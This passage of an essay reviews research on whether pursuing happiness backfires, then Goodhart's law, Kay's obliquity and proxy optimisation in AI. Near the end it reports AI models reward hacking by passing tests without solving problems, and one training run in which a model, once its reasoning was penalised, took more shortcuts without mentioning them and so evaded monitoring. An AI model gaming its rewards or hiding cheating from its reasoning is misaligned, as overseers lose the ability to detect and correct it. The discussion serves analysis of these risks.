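For a chapter published in 2003, Schooler and colleagues played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, a discordant piece that they expected listeners to find neither clearly pleasant nor unpleasant. They told some listeners to make themselves as happy as possible, some to rate their happiness continuously on a scale, and some to do both. The rest just listened. Using the scale lowered people's ratings of their happiness, while trying to be happy mainly lowered their ratings of their mood. A draft of the chapter calls the results preliminary and gives no sample size or effect size for this experiment. Using the scale may also have made listeners more accurate about their feelings without making them less happy.

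The same researchers asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999, and later asked how it had gone. The evening disappointed 83 percent of them, especially those who had planned a big party. But people who expected more enjoyment still had a slightly better time. In the researchers' regression, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment, and so with 0.18 points more actual enjoyment. The finding about preparation is better evidence for the paradox. Among people with the same expectations, those who planned to spend more time preparing enjoyed the evening less, though some of them may have been hosts who were tired from the work.

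The best-known experiment is in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011). Sixty-nine women read a fake newspaper article. One version claimed that people who can make themselves happier are more successful, healthy and popular, and the control version claimed the same about people who judge accurately. Each woman then watched a two-minute film, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a happy couple before and after the wife's sudden death.

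Among the 35 women who saw the skater, those who had read about happiness reported a less positive balance of emotions. The difference was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5. The women who had read about happiness also gave lower ratings to two abstract shapes, an indirect measure of mood, and were more disappointed with their feelings, at 3.1 on a nine-point scale against 1.7 in the control group. The article made no significant difference to women who saw the sad film. Mauss and colleagues argue that people blame themselves when they don't feel happy enough in a good situation, whereas they can blame a sad situation for making them feel bad.

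Other researchers found that trying can work. Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon, in *Trying to be happier really can work* (2013), had students listen to 12 minutes of either *The Rite of Spring* or Aaron Copland's much more cheerful *Rodeo*. The experiment had 167 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Positive Intentions, Joyful Music Key to Happiness*. Those who tried to improve their mood ended up in a better one than those who only listened, but only if they heard Copland. In a second experiment, students listened to cheerful music on five visits over two weeks, and those trying to become happier reported larger gains.

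The British Psychological Society noted weaknesses in both experiments. The first didn't measure how much anyone's mood changed, and in the second the comparison group started out slightly happier, so it may have had less room to improve. Still, the results suggest that the listeners in Schooler and colleagues' study may have failed to become happier because Stravinsky's music was a poor way to cheer up.

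Deliberate effort also seems to help outside the laboratory. In *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, a recent study that used repeated reports like Csikszentmihalyi's, people who were trying to increase good feelings reported less difficulty and more success. *From happiness to meaning*, a recent systematic review, cites an average gain in well-being of 0.29 standard deviations from programmes meant to make people happier, enough to make the average participant happier than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

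### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the pursuit of happiness. In another study, Mauss and colleagues asked 59 women in Denver seven questions about how much they valued happiness. Among women with little stress, those who scored higher were much less satisfied and more depressed. But the questions mixed two attitudes. *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024), which Mauss co-wrote, separated them using samples that totalled 1,815 people.

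The researchers distinguished aspiring to happiness, or thinking it extremely important, from being concerned about it. A concerned person agrees, for example, that if she doesn't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with her. Across the three samples in which they also measured well-being, it had a correlation of −0.44 with concern but only −0.05 with aspiration. When they controlled for concern, people with higher aspirations had better well-being.

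In one sample, 159 women kept a diary of each day's best event for eight days. Women who were more concerned about their happiness had more negative feelings about their reactions to these events, and women with more such feelings had lower well-being six months later. These findings don't prove that concern causes unhappiness, since an unhappy person has good reason to think that something is wrong. But they support Railton's distinction, because people seem able to treat happiness as very important without harm.

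Kuan-Ju Huang's *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?* (2024) followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. Huang asked how important happiness was to them as a guiding principle, which is closer to aspiring to happiness than to worrying about it. People who valued happiness more were generally more satisfied with their lives. When someone came to value it more, their life satisfaction was no different a year later, but they had more positive and more negative emotions. This is evidence against the idea that people who value happiness are usually less happy, though Huang didn't study whether the very happiest people are an exception.

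Culture may matter too. Ford, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2015), in *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being*, surveyed 786 people, mostly students. Those more motivated to pursue happiness had lower well-being in the United States and higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, with no relationship in Germany. The researchers thought this was because people in Russia and East Asia pursue happiness more through friends, family and helping others. But they used five questions from the older scale, so their results may also reflect differences in how much people worry. Individualism can't fully explain the differences, since Huang found a positive relationship in the Netherlands, another individualistic country.

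### Why the pursuit sometimes fails

Trying to be happy could backfire because watching a feeling disturbs it, because high standards lead to disappointment, or because people put their effort into the wrong activities. Disappointment has the strongest evidence, from both the film experiment and the diaries, and it explains why concern about happiness does more harm than aspiring to it.

Mill believed that watching a feeling was enough to disturb it, writing "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." The main evidence comes from the listeners who kept rating their happiness. The study by Mauss and colleagues offers evidence against his view, because the women who read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both films but felt worse only during the happy one. That isn't decisive, because the sad film gave them few good feelings to disturb. Csikszentmihalyi's volunteers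 reported great satisfaction even though he kept interrupting them to ask how they felt, so an occasional check probably does little harm.

Over the years, people who try to be happy may fail because they put their effort into the wrong things. Schooler and colleagues cite evidence that people who make wealth a central goal are less happy, perhaps because they soon get used to what they buy. Unhappy people may also be more inclined to seek wealth. proto.life's *Is the Pursuit of Happiness Overrated* (2023) describes a study of 206 people in which Mauss found that those who valued happiness more were lonelier. If people are choosing the wrong activities, they can keep aiming at happiness but need better information about what makes people happy.

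Kay treats happiness and profit as two examples of one principle, but disappointment affects them differently. Disappointment is a form of unhappiness, so being upset about not being happy makes a person less happy. A board's disappointment with low profits doesn't reduce them further, and may lead the board to work harder to raise them. The best-supported explanation for the paradox of hedonism therefore gives little support to Kay's claims about companies.

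These experiments also don't test Mill's main recommendation, which was to find something to value for its own sake. A student who listens to Stravinsky for a few minutes without trying to be happy hasn't done that. Schooler and colleagues suggest that a concert gives less pleasure to someone who goes in order to become happier than to someone who wants to hear the music. Their experiment didn't test this, because it compared the effects of different instructions on people who had all come to take part in a study.

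## Measures that become targets, for people and for machines

Governments and companies often can't measure what they want, so they aim at something they can measure. Kay uses Goodhart's law to explain why this goes wrong. Charles Goodhart proposed the law while he was an economist at the Bank of England. It seems to contradict obliquity, because Goodhart warned against aiming at a stand-in for the goal, while Kay recommends aiming at something other than the goal.

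### Two versions of the law

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could only influence it indirectly. Many picked whichever measure of the money supply had moved most closely with national income, and tried to control that. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that he meant this as a throwaway line and had limited evidence for it.

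The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, which is about the auditing of British universities. One of her examples is the upper-second-class degree, which becomes worse at distinguishing between students as everyone comes to expect one.

Goodhart described a relationship between two things, whereas Strathern's version is about the measure itself. A central bank that targets the money supply can still measure money accurately, but it can no longer rely on money to predict inflation. Strathern's wording also covers targets that don't stand in for anything else. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat targets the temperature without making temperature a bad measure, and that the number of infections is a very good measure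 of progress against smallpox. Central banks now mostly target inflation itself. Davies concludes that people should target what they care about, which is nearly the opposite of Kay's advice.

### How Kay uses it

British governments had tried to limit public borrowing since the early 1980s, partly to keep inflation down. Under the private finance initiative, companies borrowed the money to build roads and hospitals, and much of this debt didn't count as public borrowing. In a column from the 1990s, Kay pointed out that this made no difference to inflation, because the same people ultimately paid the same builders. Projects with some private money also got priority. Kay thought this was why London was getting an extension of the Jubilee line to Canary Wharf ahead of better improvements to the Underground. But he had a "nagging doubt", since most of the projects were worth building.

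In an April 2009 column, reposted by the blog Club Troppo as *A great column from John Kay*, Kay describes how the Treasury set itself the target of balancing current spending and revenue over an economic cycle. A boom in financial services brought in extra revenue from 1998 to 2000, which the Treasury used to offset its later overspending. When the surplus began to run out, the Treasury redefined the cycle so it could still claim to have met the target. Goodhart anticipates this when he says that authorities often want to show they have met their targets and may change their own behaviour to do so.

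Kay thought balancing the budget over an economic cycle was a sensible general objective but a bad binding constraint, because requiring people to meet a goal is different from encouraging them to pursue the objective behind it. In his 2010 book's chapter on interaction, he argues more generally that measurement and control distort the information they depend on.

### Why Kay and Goodhart can both be right

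Kay doesn't reconcile Goodhart's law with obliquity in these columns, but the two can plausibly be reconciled. The "direct" aims that failed in his business cases were often proxies. A share price is a proxy for what a company will earn over many years, and Marks & Spencer's record profit margin in 1998 was an even worse one. Managers who pushed these numbers up were making the mistake Goodhart described, even though they thought they were aiming at the goal itself.

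Kay's indirect aims are stand-ins for larger goals too. A mason who builds a cathedral to glorify God has chosen an intermediate goal that might not glorify God. But Kay wants people to keep balancing conflicting goals and revising them as they learn, rather than maximize one goal by building the largest cathedral possible. A mason who does this can stop building if he notices that the cathedral is bankrupting the town.

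On this account, a mission would fail in the same way as a share price if a board measured it by a proxy and pushed hard to raise that number. If ICI had measured "the innovative and responsible application of chemistry" by counting patents, and had paid its managers for each one, its chemists would probably have patented many trivial inventions.

This weakens Kay's evidence about companies. He compares firms that maximized a financial measure with firms that pursued a mission more loosely, so he can't tell whether the difference came from what the firms aimed at or how hard they pursued it. A better comparison would include firms that wanted profit but judged it over decades and with many kinds of evidence. They could keep profit as their standard of success without trying to maximize any one number, much as Railton's sophisticated hedonist does with happiness.

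Loosely held aims also have a drawback, because it is hard to tell when people are neglecting them, as they seem to have done at the older ICI. Davies argues that once an organisation is too large for a manager to keep all of it in mind, somebody has to produce numbers and act when they look wrong.

### How much pressure a proxy can take

A simple calculation shows why it matters how hard people push. Suppose a manager ranks projects by a score that equals each project's true value plus an independent error. Both the value and the error follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of a project is then its score multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from true value:

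expected value = score × 1 / (1 + 1) = score / 2

Only about one project in 90,000 scores 6 or more, and a project that scores exactly 6 has an expected value of 3. The manager will be disappointed, but still does best by choosing the project with the highest score. The error accounts for only half of the score because two fairly unusual events are much more likely together than one extreme event. A value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 6.

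Now suppose one error in a hundred comes from a distribution ten times as wide, perhaps because somebody enters the wrong figures or cheats.

| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, with occasional huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The manager would hardly notice a difference among ordinary projects. But a project that scores 6 is now much worse on average than one that scores 4, because such a high score is most likely due to a huge error. The expected value in this example slowly rises again at still higher scores. If the error is truly heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values remain fairly likely however far out one looks, the expected value of projects with very high scores can stay close to the average for all projects.

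Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal returns to its starting level as the minimum accepted score rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, its expected value instead rises without limit.

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train a chatbot to get high scores from it. To limit the harm from the reward model's mistakes, they penalise the chatbot for departing too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed, because the chatbot can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous, mistaken score. But they found little sign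 of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. Even if a chatbot gave the highest-scoring text they could find in 1 percent of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

Selecting harder on a proxy can also undo earlier gains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal that can only range from 0 to 1 and a proxy whose error has a heavy, power-law tail. As they selected for higher proxy scores, the goal first improved, then got sharply worse, and ended up no better than with no selection. They suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal could be unsafe here for choosing anything narrower than the top 14 percent. This warning depends heavily on their assumptions. In another of their examples, where the goal could also take extreme values, the harm appeared only when they kept about one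 candidate in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with what they wanted. Yet the version that scored best on that measure achieved less than 2 percent of the best possible result.

These calculations mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is unlikely when people cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). When the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy still improves the goal without limit. They call this benign because the goal rises even though the proxy gradually stops distinguishing between the top candidates. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in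 which large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. In that case, optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from results like these that developers need a limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI, since nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will start to do harm. That uncertainty is real, but they also call the harmful case the plausible default. The mathematics alone doesn't support that claim, because it shows only what follows from each kind of error. The tests by Kwa and colleagues also give some evidence against heavy tails.

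Goodhart has studied a less drastic remedy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers people who can alter the information that a prediction model uses about them. If the cost of altering an item rises with the square of the change, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the model's squared weights. Suppose a lender puts a weight of 1 on one item, producing a bias of 1. If the lender instead puts a weight of a quarter on each of four equally informative items, the bias is 4 × (1/4)², or a quarter as much. This gives some mathematical support to Kay's preference for balancing several goals, although the lender is still using a formula.

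### Penalising what a model writes

Google gave a recent example of Goodhart's law when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. AI models trained by trial and error sometimes find shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The models often mention these shortcuts in the reasoning they write before answering, which lets developers catch them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

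Under the penalty, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end as at the start.

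This fits Goodhart's wording closely. Before the penalty, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, which was a useful regularity. Once training put pressure on the reasoning, the share fell to less than two in three. In a comparable run without this pressure, the rate stayed roughly the same, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google's run was small, however, and didn't contribute to any model the company released.

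Google responds by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. This is an indirect way to reduce cheating, but developers still have to act on the shortcuts they find, for example by rewarding honest solutions more accurately. Some progress seems possible. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

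### Searching a maze without aiming for the exit

A measure can also mislead even when it is accurate and nobody is cheating. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many robot controllers, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats the process. One version favored controllers whose robots finished closest to the exit, measured by straight-line distance. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and favored controllers whose robots finished far from where others had.

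In the harder of two mazes, the search that rewarded closeness to the exit found a way out in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search did so in 39. Choosing controllers at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness did not help. Both searches could solve the easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit. Robots that drove into one scored higher than robots that set off along the correct route, which first led away from the exit. The algorithm therefore kept copying the stuck robots. In novelty search, a dead end stopped being rewarded after a few robots had reached it, so later robots had to learn to go somewhere else.

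This is good evidence for Kay's claim that the best route may lead away from the goal, but not for avoiding direct aims in general. If Lehman and Stanley had given the algorithm a map, they could have scored the robots by walking distance to the exit. Novelty search also works poorly when there are too many useless ways to be different. When the researchers opened the maze's outer wall, robots could find endless new places to go outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the direct search. They still needed the original goal to recognise when a robot had reached the exit and the search could stop.

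Later researchers mostly combined novelty with a goal. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, which divides possible solutions into types and keeps the best of each. A robot's designers might keep the fastest way of walking for each pattern of leg use, for example, so the robot has alternatives if it loses a leg. Google DeepMind used a related method in AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improves computer programs. It optimizes a measured result by scoring each program automatically, but it also keeps a varied collection of programs to help it avoid dead ends.

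### Problems with checkable answers

Mathematics is a good test of Kay's limits on obliquity because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. When developers train models on problems like this, they can reward correct answers directly. If the formal statement matches the question, passing the check is the same as solving the problem, so there is no error for the model to exploit.

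This success is compatible with Kay's conditions for directness, which formal proof meets about as well as Sudoku does. But it counts against his view that complexity and ignorance make the direct approach fail, because nobody knew what the proof would look like or how to find it. In mathematics, as in the Canadian Pacific Railway's search for a mountain pass, people can recognise success when they see it, though the search may still involve many detours and abandoned ideas.

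In 2010 Kay wrote that computers are very good at solving specified problems but less useful "when we are not quite sure what the problem is". He therefore called the computer a decision-making aid, not a decision maker. The contrast between the two kinds of problem is now weaker than he suggested. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with checkable answers.

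The difference Kay had in mind still partly holds in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. No program could have made that judgment by checking the work against a known answer, so developers can't train models to do this kind of research as directly as they can train them to write proofs. They can train a model to predict what experts will approve of, but that prediction is a proxy, and a model that optimizes it may learn to impress the experts instead of doing better research.
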